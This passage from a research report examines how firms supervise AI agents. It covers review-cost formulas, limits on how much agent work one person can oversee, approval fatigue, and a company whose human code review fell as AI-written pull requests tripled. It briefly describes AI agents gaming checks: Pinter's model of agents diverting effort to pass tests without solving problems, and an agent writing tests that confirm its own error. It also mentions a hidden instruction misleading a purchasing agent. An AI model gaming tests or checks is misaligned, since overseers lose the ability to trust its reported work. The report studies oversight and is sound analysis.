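If the result is below 0 the firm reviews everything, and if it is above 1 it reviews nothing. With h at $4 and β at 1.5, the cheapest policy changes as follows when review becomes more expensive:

| Cost of one review | Unreviewed share | Total cost per action | An action worth $7 | An action worth $9 |
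|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | 0% | $4.00 | Delegate | Delegate |
| $5.00 | 8% | $4.96 | Delegate | Delegate |
| $7.51 | 29% | $7.00 | Break even | Delegate |
| $10.00 | 50% | $8.50 | Keep from the agent | Delegate |
| $11.10 | 59% | $9.00 | Keep from the agent | Break even |
| $16.00 | 100% | $10.00 | Keep from the agent | Keep from the agent |

"Worth" means what the firm gains by giving the action to an agent instead of choosing its next best option, before subtracting the costs of reviews and mistakes.

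When a shortage of reviewers raises the cost of a review from $5 to $10, the firm stops delegating the action worth $7, as the brake hypothesis predicts. It still delegates the action worth $9 but reviews only half of the results, down from 92 percent. The effect of the shortage on a task therefore depends on the value of the work.

In this example, a review prevents $4 of harm. As long as reviews cost less than that, the firm reviews every action it delegates, and a higher review cost can only make it delegate less. Above $4, it starts to skip reviews. The total cost of delegating an action never exceeds $10, because the firm can always skip every review and accept the harm, which is h × (1 + β). A shortage of reviewers, however severe, will therefore not stop the firm from delegating actions worth more than $10. At $16 per review, it delegates those actions without reviewing any of them.

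A shortage of reviewers may also lead to a queue instead of a higher price. Darapaneni and colleagues allow for this by limiting the number of reviews, and say that a firm that reaches the limit either buys more capacity or accepts the loss. Suppose a firm has 1,000 possible actions worth $9 each, and each review costs $5. With enough reviewers, it delegates all 1,000 and leaves 83 unreviewed. If its staff can do only 300 reviews, its most profitable choice is to delegate about 735 and leave 435 unreviewed. Delegation falls by about a quarter, while the unreviewed share of delegated actions rises from 8 to 59 percent. The firm could keep that share at 8 percent by delegating only 327 actions, but it would earn about $1,320 instead of $1,830.

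### How far to trust the numbers

Darapaneni and colleagues call the formula conceptual and say that nobody has estimated its parameters. The $4 and the 1.5 above match their medium-stakes example, in which harm is four-fifths of the cost of review, but they didn't measure that ratio in a firm. They say researchers should first measure the harm from an unreviewed action.

Their chapter also applies Gordon and Loeb's well-known result on information security to the control of agents. The result is that spending on security should never exceed about 37 percent of the expected loss. This conflicts with the formula, under which the cheapest policy at $5 per review spends $4.58 on reviews to guard against $10 of harm, or 46 percent. Gordon and Loeb assume that protection has steeply falling returns, while in the formula every review removes all the harm from the action reviewed. A manager setting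 a budget would have to know which assumption is closer to the truth.

The second one is certainly too generous, because reviewers miss errors. If a review prevents only half of the $4 harm, and the missed errors don't spread, a* becomes 25 percent at $5 per review and 67 percent at $10. The firm reviews less because each review is worth less. It also delegates less, because the total cost at $10 per review rises from $8.50 to $9.33 and delegating the $9 action no longer pays. A firm that overrates its reviewers will therefore delegate too much, believing that they will catch the errors.

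Average harm also doesn't reflect the risk that a single error ruins the firm. A small company may not survive one bad payment of $400,000, even if the expected harm is $4 per payment. Such a company would be right to review large payments at almost any price, or to keep the agent from handling them. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend setting the share of actions that go unreviewed separately for each class of action, which deals with part of this problem.

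### When somebody else pays for the mistake

The calculations so far assume that the firm pays for all the harm its agents do. If it pays for only half, h is $2 in its own calculation. At $10 per review, the best unreviewed share is then above 1, so the firm reviews nothing and its cost per action is $5. The $7 action, which the firm had withdrawn from its agent when it paid for all the harm, now earns it $2. Outsiders bear the other $5 of harm, so the firm and outsiders together lose $3 each time the agent takes this action.

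This can happen even when the firm bears more than half of the harm. With these figures, the firm resumes delegating the $7 action once it bears less than about 71 percent of the harm, and leaves 84 percent of the actions unread. At 62.5 percent or less, it drops review altogether. An outside observer would see that the firm has plenty of use for agents but no interest in hiring reviewers, and might conclude that it doesn't need reviewers.

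Economists call harm to people who had no part in a decision an externality. In the purchasing example, the rival supplier lost orders because of an agent it had never dealt with. Darapaneni and colleagues stress that liability can correct this only if someone can trace the harm to its source. Here the hidden instruction, the model, the limits on the agent's spending and the monthly review schedule all contributed, so the firm can be made to pay only if there are records of what the agent read and did. A firm that expects to escape blame because its records are poor will behave as if its share of the harm were small.

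Catalini and colleagues add that a firm pays the whole cost of checking its agents thoroughly, but its competitors can use the tools and precedents this creates. They conclude that firms that bear less than the full harm will verify too little.

Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines what happens when all firms do this. In this model, AI agents divert some of their computing capacity to tasks that look like achievements, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Diverting more capacity makes a loss that hits every firm more likely. An investor deciding how much AI to buy takes that risk as given, since one firm hardly affects it. Because every investor reasons this way, they can buy more AI than is good for society in the one-sector version of the model.

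When all firms in Pinter's model verify more, their agents do more useful work, the firms want more employees, and wages rise. Higher wages reduce the profit from useful work, which gives the agents more reason to divert capacity and undoes part of the gain. A small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can still make people better off. With two sectors, the result on investment can reverse, and firms may buy too little AI in one of them. Pinter also asked leading AI models for plausible parameter values. Their central answers implied little diversion for now, but this is odd evidence because Pinter's model is about AI agents that divert capacity from useful work.

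The gap between private and public cost doesn't depend on whether an agent pursues the wrong goal, as Pinter's agents do, or just makes a mistake, as a payment agent does when it misreads a bank account number. An unpaid supplier loses the same amount either way.

### Keeping a person in charge of a better machine

By this reasoning, a firm should hand over decisions as agents become more accurate, because h falls. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) gives a reason why it might not. In their model, a firm decides whether a person or an AI has the final say. The AI's choices are closer to what the firm wants, but the person can learn about the case by making an effort, and has less reason to do so when the AI will decide. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares the danger of the person making less effort to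 falling asleep at the wheel.

Suppose an AI picks the right supplier 88 percent of the time and a purchasing manager, working alone, does so 85 percent of the time. If the manager has the final say, the manager investigates, considers the AI's suggestion, and chooses correctly 93 percent of the time. If the AI has the final say, the manager stops investigating and accuracy is 88 percent. The firm should therefore leave the decision with the manager, even though the AI is more accurate than the manager working alone. These percentages are invented, but the conclusion holds for any others in the same order.

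Athey and colleagues also conclude that a firm wanting the person's effort may invest less in making the AI reliable, or accept an AI that may be biased, because people pay more attention to a tool they can't fully trust. Aghion and Tirole describe the reverse case, in which a busy superior's absence encourages the subordinate to investigate.

This reason to limit an agent's autonomy would hold even in a firm with no shortage of reviewers. It applies only where a person's effort is useful. Few people could learn anything about a €30 stationery invoice that the agent doesn't already know, so the firm loses nothing if they stop trying. But when a new supplier sends its bank details, one phone call can prevent a large loss, so the firm has good reason to leave the decision to the person who would make that call.

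## How much AI work can one person supervise, and how fast can a firm add more?

The span-of-control formula assumes that a supervisor checks the sixtieth task of the day as carefully as the first. Dhanorkar and colleagues found little research on how people oversee agents in real workplaces, so most measurements of human limits come from other jobs, mainly running robots and prescribing drugs. These suggest that the formula overestimates how much AI work one person can supervise.

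### Eight robots or a hundred

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can run the *fan-out*. *Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, relates this number to how long a robot stays active on its own and how long each interaction with it takes. If a robot works for eight minutes after one minute of attention, one person can run about eight of them. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in Olsen and Wood's tests with simulated robots, the benefit of adding more leveled off at about eight, but that some tasks have no such plateau.

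Giving one person too many robots can make the overall result worse. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots*, Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009) had people run 4, 8 or 12 robots in a simulated search for disaster victims. Those who had to both steer the robots and work their cameras did better with 8 robots than with 4 or 12. If AI agents are similar, giving a busy supervisor one more could reduce the firm's total output.

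The simple ratio also leaves out the time drones spend waiting for help. A drone may wait while the operator recalls what it was doing, while the operator helps other drones, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell added these delays to a simulation in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (2008), and the predicted number of drones per operator fell by up to 67 percent, mainly because operators lost track of the situation. Even under management by exception, the number fell by 36 percent.

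Cuts of that size would reduce a span of 15 agents to about five, or to about ten under management by exception. The reduction may be smaller in offices, since an invoice can wait an hour without harm.

The most impressive example of one person supervising many machines comes from a military exercise in November 2021. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders who took turns running swarms of up to 139 aerial and 44 ground robots, plus as many as 100 simulated ones. Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. Only 3.2 percent of the 12,181 usable estimates showed overload, or about half an hour out of 17 hours, and the researchers concluded that one person can supervise a mixed swarm of 100 robots.

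The commanders had considerable advantages. Both had helped build the system and had worked on the project since 2017, and other people changed the batteries and watched for safety in the field. Some measurements were also unreliable, because the noise meter kept failing and the researchers had to estimate visual workload with a model.

More importantly, the commanders directed groups of robots rather than checking a hundred pieces of work. They picked a "play" for a group and adjusted it, like a quarterback, according to Oregon State University. An exercise can succeed even if some robots are knocked out, and many were. An accounts office can direct a hundred agents in the same way, but it can't accept that a few payments will go wrong.

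Driverless taxis are a commercial example. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles (Waymo, 2026), or one for every 43 cars, though the cars may not all be on the road at once. The ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cars need help. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026), none of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions would disclose this.

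The estimates for office agents are mostly opinions. In *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (2026), Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents, says he thinks people can keep track of "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites no experiment to support the number, although it is close to the robot results.

*At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) summarizes figures that Anthropic published on its own staff. The summary appeared on the blog of a company that sells agent tools. By August 2026, the agents that employees started and steered were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed more than half their week to read everything their agents wrote. Interactive sessions were idle about 80 percent of the time, waiting for a person to answer.

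The 80 percent figure is less alarming than it sounds because, as Neely (2026) points out in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, if the clock keeps running overnight, the hours an employee spends asleep at home count as a bottleneck. The reading time is harder to discount.

### Why more requests can mean less scrutiny

Hospitals have long asked busy doctors to respond to software warnings. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn of an allergy or a clash with another drug, and the doctor can change the order or override the warning. An AI agent's request for approval is similar in that one quick click lets the work continue.

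Doctors often override the drug warnings they see when ordering medication. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which the average override rate ranged from 46 to 96 percent. Depending on the study, reviewers judged 29 to 100 percent of the overrides appropriate, for instance because the patient had already taken the drug without trouble. But the five studies that looked for harm all found more adverse drug events after inappropriate overrides.

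A high approval rate is poor evidence of carelessness. If 98 percent of an agent's invoices are correct, a clerk who approves 98 percent of them may be reading every one. To find out, a manager would have to check whether the clerk rejects the incorrect ones.

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to showing what wears reviewers down. The researchers analyzed three and a half years of records from 112 clinicians at health centers in and around New York, including nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30 percent. It also fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

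Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20 percent of them. If the 30 percent drop applied to each additional reminder, doubling the number to six would cut the acceptance rate to about 7 percent. The clinician would then act on fewer reminders in total, 0.41 per visit instead of 0.6. This is only a rough guide, because Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not vary the number of reminders.

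Ancker and colleagues found no effect from the number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year. Clinicians' responses to six newly introduced reminders also did not fade over time, although the paper cites another study in which responses to a recruitment alert fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. If these findings carry over to supervising AI agents, shortening the reviewer's day may help less than reducing the number of requests that come with each decision.

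False alarms cause a different problem, because clinicians can get into the habit of overriding them and miss the warnings that matter (*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*). *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reports that 30 of 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors found mainly negative effects, and that in some cases staff deliberately switched off the alarms.

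*Approval fatigue* is the equivalent for agents. For example, an invoice agent might ask for approval only when a supplier's bank details change, which happens five times a day, so the clerk has time to phone all five suppliers. If the manager reacts to a scare by requiring a person to approve all 500 of the day's invoices, the five changed accounts arrive among 495 requests that need only a click, and the clerk has much less time for phone calls. The firm would record a hundred times as many human approvals, but the payments most likely to go wrong would get less attention.

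### How seventeen developers cope

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 software developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The interviews show how some developers deal with these limits. The researchers divide supervision into setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the work afterwards.

Developers found each of these harder than it sounds. Some had little say over how their agent worked, because another team had set it up. When planning, they struggled to judge how much to tell an agent. One gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a stop at T. The agent writes a program that always stops at T, but the developer wanted a setting for how long to stop.

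Developers talked most about reviewing finished work. Reading code they had not written was slow, and one spent "quite a bit of time" working out how to change a font size. When they asked an agent to fix a mistake, it might also change something elsewhere, so they felt they had to review everything again. A task that takes six minutes to review can therefore take twelve or eighteen if the first draft is wrong.

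To keep up, the developers took shortcuts. Several checked the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on test results instead of reading the code, or skimmed the names of its main parts for anything odd. One gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident if they agreed.

When developers lacked the knowledge to judge the AI's work, they tended to trust it. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language that had been new to them a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." This developer took the time to check the work but may not have had the skill to spot a mistake. A firm that measured supervisory capacity in hours would count this as a full review.

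The developers also checked the agents' work more closely when more was at stake. One who worked on part of a larger system read and approved every line, because colleagues would need to know exactly what the code did. Another was happy to let an agent "just run wild" on a demonstration that nobody would use afterwards. Dhanorkar and colleagues see the shortcuts as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, which seems fair, though they add that some may be too risky to keep.

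Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The participants were heavy users at mostly well-funded technology firms, so other staff probably find supervision harder. The researchers suspect that the developers rarely watched agents work because the tasks were small, and longer tasks may have changed that since.

### What skill adds

A more skilled supervisor should be able to handle more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent and 600 words of output, while each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words.

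Claude, Anthropic's own model, read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precise the instructions were, what the user asked it to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating is specific to the task, so an accountant who has never programmed in Python can count as an expert when asking for a Python script that reconciles accounts. A senior programmer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a beginner.

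Much of the gap between five and 12 actions disappears after adjusting for other differences between users. Experts may, for example, choose different work or use newer models. Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, and found about 9 percent more actions for each step up the scale. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to about 41 percent more actions, compared with 140 percent in the raw figures.

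The differences in success are larger, and these figures are already adjusted for similar factors:

| How the session ended | Novice | Intermediate or above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Verified success means Claude judged the session a success and found at least one piece of hard evidence, such as a passed test, saved code that matched the request, or the user's confirmation. Novices were also more likely to give up. Of their sessions that hit trouble, 19 percent failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

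The study can't show that training a novice to intermediate level would double the success rate. Anthropic compared people who already differed, and it adjusted only for differences it could measure. People who are good at their jobs may also be more patient or work at firms with better tools.

Another problem is that Claude rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, which may account for some of the link between expertise and verified success. A session that goes smoothly may make its user look more competent. Someone who asks the agent to run tests will probably get a higher expertise rating for asking, and will also be more likely to have a passed test as proof of success.

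A successful session also doesn't show that the user supervised the agent well, because Anthropic couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterwards or whether it had hidden defects. If one instruction sets off 12 actions instead of five, the expert has delegated more per instruction but may not have checked more. Skilled users could therefore get more work from agents without reviewing a larger share of it.

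Still, the results are fairly encouraging for a firm short of supervisors. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a firm may not need many experts. Knowing the subject also seemed to matter more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for everyone else. If this holds up, a firm's existing accountants could learn to direct agents that write accounting software, although someone may still have to check that software's security.

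### Hiring people to watch the agents

A firm that is short of supervisors can try to hire more. The closest workforce survey is *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025), from the IAPP, an association of privacy and AI governance professionals. Only 10 of 671 respondents said they would need no more AI governance staff in the next 12 months. Yet only 23.5 percent named finding qualified AI professionals as part of the challenge. Many of these organizations may have been short of money for new posts rather than candidates.

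The survey dates from spring 2024, before most firms had agents to supervise. It also covers people who write policies and assess risks, and they are not usually the people who check the invoices an agent handles. A firm could have an excellent governance department and still lack people who know its suppliers well enough to do that checking.

More recent figures are mixed. ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, found in its 2026 survey that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year. Privacy teams are one of the two groups most often put in charge of AI governance, according to Sentinella and colleagues, so some firms may be adding this work to teams that are losing staff. But Intelligent CISO, a magazine for security executives, reports that among organizations adding roles in 2026, 30 percent had hired AI governance analysts and 34 percent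 AI security specialists.

Some firms may create a new job for supervising agents. PYMNTS's *Productivity Gains Rise When Companies Pair AI Agents With Strong Oversight* describes a *Harvard Business Review* article from February 2026 that proposes "agent managers". They would set targets for agents, monitor the results for accuracy and bias, and audit decisions. This would at least settle who is responsible when an agent makes a mistake, which is often unclear. But a firm gains no hours of review if it gives the title to an accountant who already checks invoices, and it may lose some to extra meetings.

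Managing agents takes up agents' time as well as people's. Neely reports that "meta work" rose from 10 to 22 percent of Anthropic's agent sessions in six months. Meta work includes managing other agents, writing standing instructions, building monitors and checking output. Some of it probably saves human attention later, which adds to supervisory capacity.

Hiring and training are unlikely to keep up with a rapid increase in output. At Anthropic, according to Fortin, engineers were saving code changes five times as often as six months earlier. The firm in the Penrose example doubled its reviewers every six months, but if its agents' output grew as fast as Anthropic's, each reviewer would have two and a half times as much to check after six months. Few firms are growing their use of agents that quickly, but most would also need more than six months to double their reviewers.

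### Choosing what to read

If a firm can't add reviewers fast enough, it can ration their time. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, gives a formula for the smallest share of work a firm must review to reach a given quality:

k = (p − s) / ((1 − s) × c)

p is the share of finished work that must be correct, s is the share the agent gets right unaided, and c is the share of errors a reviewer catches and corrects. The first row below is Azevedo's example, and the other rows also set c to 65 percent.

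| Agent is right | Target | Share to review |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 80% | 85% |
| 75% | 80% | 31% |
| 75% | 90% | 92% |
| 75% | 95% | Out of reach |
| 90% | 95% | 77% |

In the fourth row, reviewing everything would raise quality only to about 91 percent, because the reviewer misses a third of the errors. More reviewers of the same skill wouldn't help unless they checked each other's work. The firm would need a better agent or better reviewers. Otherwise, it would have to keep the task from the agent. In this case, a shortage of skill limits delegation no matter how many hours of review are available.

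The formula assumes that errors are spread evenly. When they aren't, firms can catch more of them by reviewing the work most likely to contain errors. Suppose 900 of 1,000 invoices come from familiar suppliers and have a 1 percent error rate, while the other 100 come from new suppliers and have a 20 percent error rate, for a total of 29 errors. A clerk with time to review 100 invoices would encounter about three errors by picking at random and about 20 by reading only the new suppliers' invoices. At a 65 percent catch rate, the clerk would correct about two errors with the first method and 13 with the second, though both leave 90 percent of the invoices unreviewed.

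Hospitals have had some success with sending doctors fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a medical center whose new system produced 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of them clinically insignificant. The center withdrew the system and redesigned it to send 75 percent fewer alerts, and doctors accepted it more readily. The account is secondhand and doesn't cover whether patients fared better. Poly and colleagues suggest first reducing the types of alert that doctors are usually right to override, such as duplicate-drug alerts.

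A firm may decide too early that it can safely skip some reviews. Azevedo calls one version of this mistake *masking*. If an agent gets 67 percent of its work right and reviewers fix 70 percent of the errors, 90 percent of the finished work is correct. A manager who sees only the finished work may decide that the agent no longer needs reviewers, but without them only 67 percent would be correct. Azevedo recommends basing an agent's authority on its work before anyone corrects it, which means keeping the original drafts.

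Azevedo is an independent researcher whose tests are mostly simulations, so the percentages are illustrative. But the arithmetic behind masking doesn't depend on simulation, and a firm can check it against its own records. Reviewing a small random sample as well as the high-risk cases would show whether the invoices the firm considers safe really are.

### Letting software do the checking

Automated checks can add supervisory capacity much faster than hiring does. A program that finds duplicates by comparing each invoice with earlier ones is as reliable on the five-hundredth invoice as on the first. Someone still has to write the check and decide what counts as a duplicate, but that work then covers every invoice the agent processes.

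The idea works best where a computer can tell whether the result is right. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) call software "somewhat the exception" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, because its errors surface quickly and programs can verify much of it. They say that legal work needs a qualified practitioner to verify it. A law firm with too few experienced lawyers can use software to check that a cited case exists, but it will still need a lawyer to judge whether the case supports the argument.

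One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues thought that perfect tests would make it unnecessary to read an agent's code, but insisted that people must review the tests and take full responsibility for them. Supervisors would then review tests instead of code. This may take fewer hours, but skill would matter even more because an error in a test can let the same mistake through thousands of times.

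Automated checks can also share the blind spots of the agents they check. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a check misses 20 of them. If a second check also misses a fifth of mistakes, but independently of the first, only four get through. If both checks miss the same mistakes, all 20 get through and the second check only gives false confidence. For example, an agent that has misread the company's tax rules might apply the wrong rate and then write a test that expects that rate.

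Two agents built on the same model, or given the same faulty instructions, are likely to overlap in this way, so the developer had less reason to be reassured when two agents agreed. In Azevedo's simulated workflows, components that relied on a common source had correlated errors, and quality dropped by 29 percent when that source failed. It is not known how much the blind spots of real agents and checkers overlap, but the amount determines how many people a firm can safely replace with software.

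Firms can reduce the overlap by having a different system run the second check, as Neely suggests, or by comparing the work with something the agent didn't produce. For example, calling the supplier is a good way to check an invoice, partly because the supplier hasn't seen the agent's reasoning.

### Where the next supervisors come from

Most people learn to check work by doing it. A junior accountant who has entered thousands of invoices can spot an unusual one, and after some years can supervise others. If agents enter the invoices instead, the firm saves the junior's wages now but may lack a supervisor later.

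Hiring fewer juniors reduces the number of senior reviewers only after a delay, so the effect is easy to overlook. Suppose a firm has ten senior reviewers and loses one a year. It hires two juniors a year, one of whom leaves while the other becomes a senior reviewer after six years. If the firm starts hiring only one junior a year, it will still have ten reviewers for the next six years, because the juniors already in training keep getting promoted. After that, the number falls by one every two years, and hiring more juniors would take another six years to help.

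There is some evidence that entry-level work is shrinking where AI is most useful. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most AI-exposed jobs was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find widespread displacement.

Canadian evidence is less worrying. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that the decline had at least partly another cause, such as a weak economy. Both findings can be true, because young people in exposed jobs may fall behind in one country while most of the decline in another has other causes. Neither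 study followed young workers long enough to see how many became competent supervisors.

Firms could instead train juniors by having them check agents' work from the start. The juniors would see more invoices in a month than their predecessors saw in a year. But if relying on agents makes people worse at overseeing them, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues, a junior who has never done the work starts at a further disadvantage. Trainers might therefore be wise to have juniors enter some invoices by hand, even though the agent would be quicker.

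## What happened to review when agents multiplied the output of software teams?

Software teams ran into the shortage of supervisors earlier than most departments. A *pull request* is a set of changes that a programmer or an agent proposes to a shared program. In *code review*, a colleague reads the proposal and approves it or asks for changes before someone merges it. The systems that store code log these steps, so researchers can count how much work nobody reviewed, which they can rarely do for other departments' work, such as invoices.

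### A company that ordered twice the output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business software company told several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

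The company achieved its doubling in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI with the change among coworkers whose use stayed the same in those months. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the old level with heavier use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, so better models or something unrelated to AI may explain it.

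The company set no cap on AI use, so money did not limit how much code the agents wrote. Its monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. By then, it labeled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the amount of code per reviewer may have more than tripled.

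For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company had about 310 in April 2026. Applying the percentages in the study to those totals gives roughly this picture:

| What people did with the pull request | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved it without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review it | 11 | 99 |
| **Total** | **100** | **310** |

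People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, yet the share left unreviewed rose from 11 to 32 percent. Most of the additional reviews were approvals without a comment. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month while approving about twice as many without comment. It's hard to believe that reviewers read as carefully as before when they had twice as many pull requests to review and those were longer, though some approvals without a comment may have followed a careful reading, since good code needs no comment.

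The company could instead have limited its agents to keep human review at 89 percent of pull requests. The same number of human reviews would then have been enough for about 237 pull requests, not 310. Output would have been about a quarter lower, though still more than twice the early-2025 level. The company chose the extra output and had software do more of the reviewing, with the share of pull requests that got an automated AI review rising from about 19 to 84 percent.

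### The queue came first

The records offer some evidence on whether a shortage of reviewers caused this change. The slowest tenth of merged pull requests took increasingly long during 2025, eventually reaching about 66 hours or more from the first saved change to the merge. Waiting times fell in early 2026 as more changes bypassed human review.

Reviews with comments did not return to their old speed. The slowest tenth of pull requests with review comments took at least about 63 hours before the surge, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026. The company shortened the average wait by sending fewer changes through such reviews. Late in the period, it also began letting AI review and approve some changes without a person.

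Congestion came before the drop in review, which fits the unsupervised-deployment hypothesis well. But the company may also have come to trust its automated reviewers during those months, so the order of events doesn't prove the hypothesis.

Reviewers do not seem to have given AI-written code less scrutiny. He et al. compared AI-written pull requests with human-written ones of similar size from the same developer in the same month. The AI-written ones drew about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first human review to merge. They were also no less likely to get a human review. The drop in review therefore seems to have affected people's code as well, and a manager who monitors only the agents' work could easily miss that.

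### Do stable reverts mean stable quality?

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because it broke something. Reverts fell slightly as a share of the company's pull requests, and the share did not rise when individual developers adopted AI. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that many defects and maintenance problems don't lead to reverts.

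A team reverts a change only if somebody notices a problem and decides that undoing the change is the best remedy. The team may instead repair the fault with another pull request. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer's bug fixes had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. They could not tell whether the extra fixes were for old defects or new ones.

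The researchers checked whether developers soon had to repair their own AI-written work. In the 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change, the developer who submitted it was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the codebase. But this check misses any bug that a colleague fixed or that took a month to appear.

Rapid growth can also make the revert rate look lower than it is. Suppose a team merges 100 changes in January and 200 in July, and always reverts 3 percent of its changes six months after merging them. In July it reverts three changes from January, which is 1.5 percent of the number it merges that month, even though it will later revert 3 percent of July's changes too. The distortion is smaller when teams find mistakes within days, as they often do with software.

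If quality did hold up, the automated reviewers may have been good, or the old human reviews may not have caught much. Either would be a reasonable argument for less human review. But code review also teaches colleagues how the program works, and a count of reverts doesn't measure that.

### Much more code, a few more releases

Data from one company can't show whether human review limits the whole software industry. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Matching developers within the same year would have been less reliable because many who appeared not to use AI were using it privately.

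Three generations of tools together raised the number of *commits*, or saved sets of changes, by about 180 percent. *Releases*, the finished versions that a project publishes, rose by only about 30 percent. The contrast is a little unfair, because the first figure includes agents that work alone in the background and the second does not. Agents that work alongside a developer allow a cleaner comparison:

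| Measure of output | Increase |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 741% |
| Files changed | 187% |
| Commits | 109% |
| Pull requests opened | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 26% |
| Releases | 20% |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline down the table to people, who still have to assemble, review and release what AI writes. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If the previous stage produces A times as much and people work no harder, their best-fitting values imply that the next stage's output is multiplied by:

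(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Demirer and colleagues estimate that doubling the code raises the next stage's output by about 43 percent. A tenfold increase raises it by about 59 percent, and even unlimited code would add almost nothing beyond that. They based these estimates on an older type of tool that only completes code as a developer types, and they consider them suggestive. Agents did better than their formula predicts, probably because agents help with the later stages too.

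Code review can explain only part of the decline. The increase shrinks from 741 to 109 percent before anyone opens a pull request, when colleagues would not normally have reviewed the code. Part of that drop may only reflect that agents write longer code. Review could help explain the later fall from 65 percent for pull requests to 20 percent for releases, but so could testing, planning and the release calendar. A team that releases a new version every month may keep doing so even when each version contains twice as much. Some of the decline also appears with two products that contain no AI, so the measurements may account for a little of it.

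App store data suggest that review is not the only limit. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before the surge to about 100,000 in April 2026, but total use of new apps did not rise. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 percent. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time for them, and more code reviewers would not solve the second problem.

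The study also can't show whether firms skip reviews, because its model treats unreviewed AI output as worthless. The company that He and colleagues studied merged a lot of it and presumably thought it had some value. Demirer and colleagues do show that people can limit finished output without limiting delegation. Developers gave agents far more work even though releases grew slowly. Background agents may add to the pressure on reviewers, since they raised pull requests by 72 percent but commits by only 34 percent.

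### More automatic approval, more interruptions

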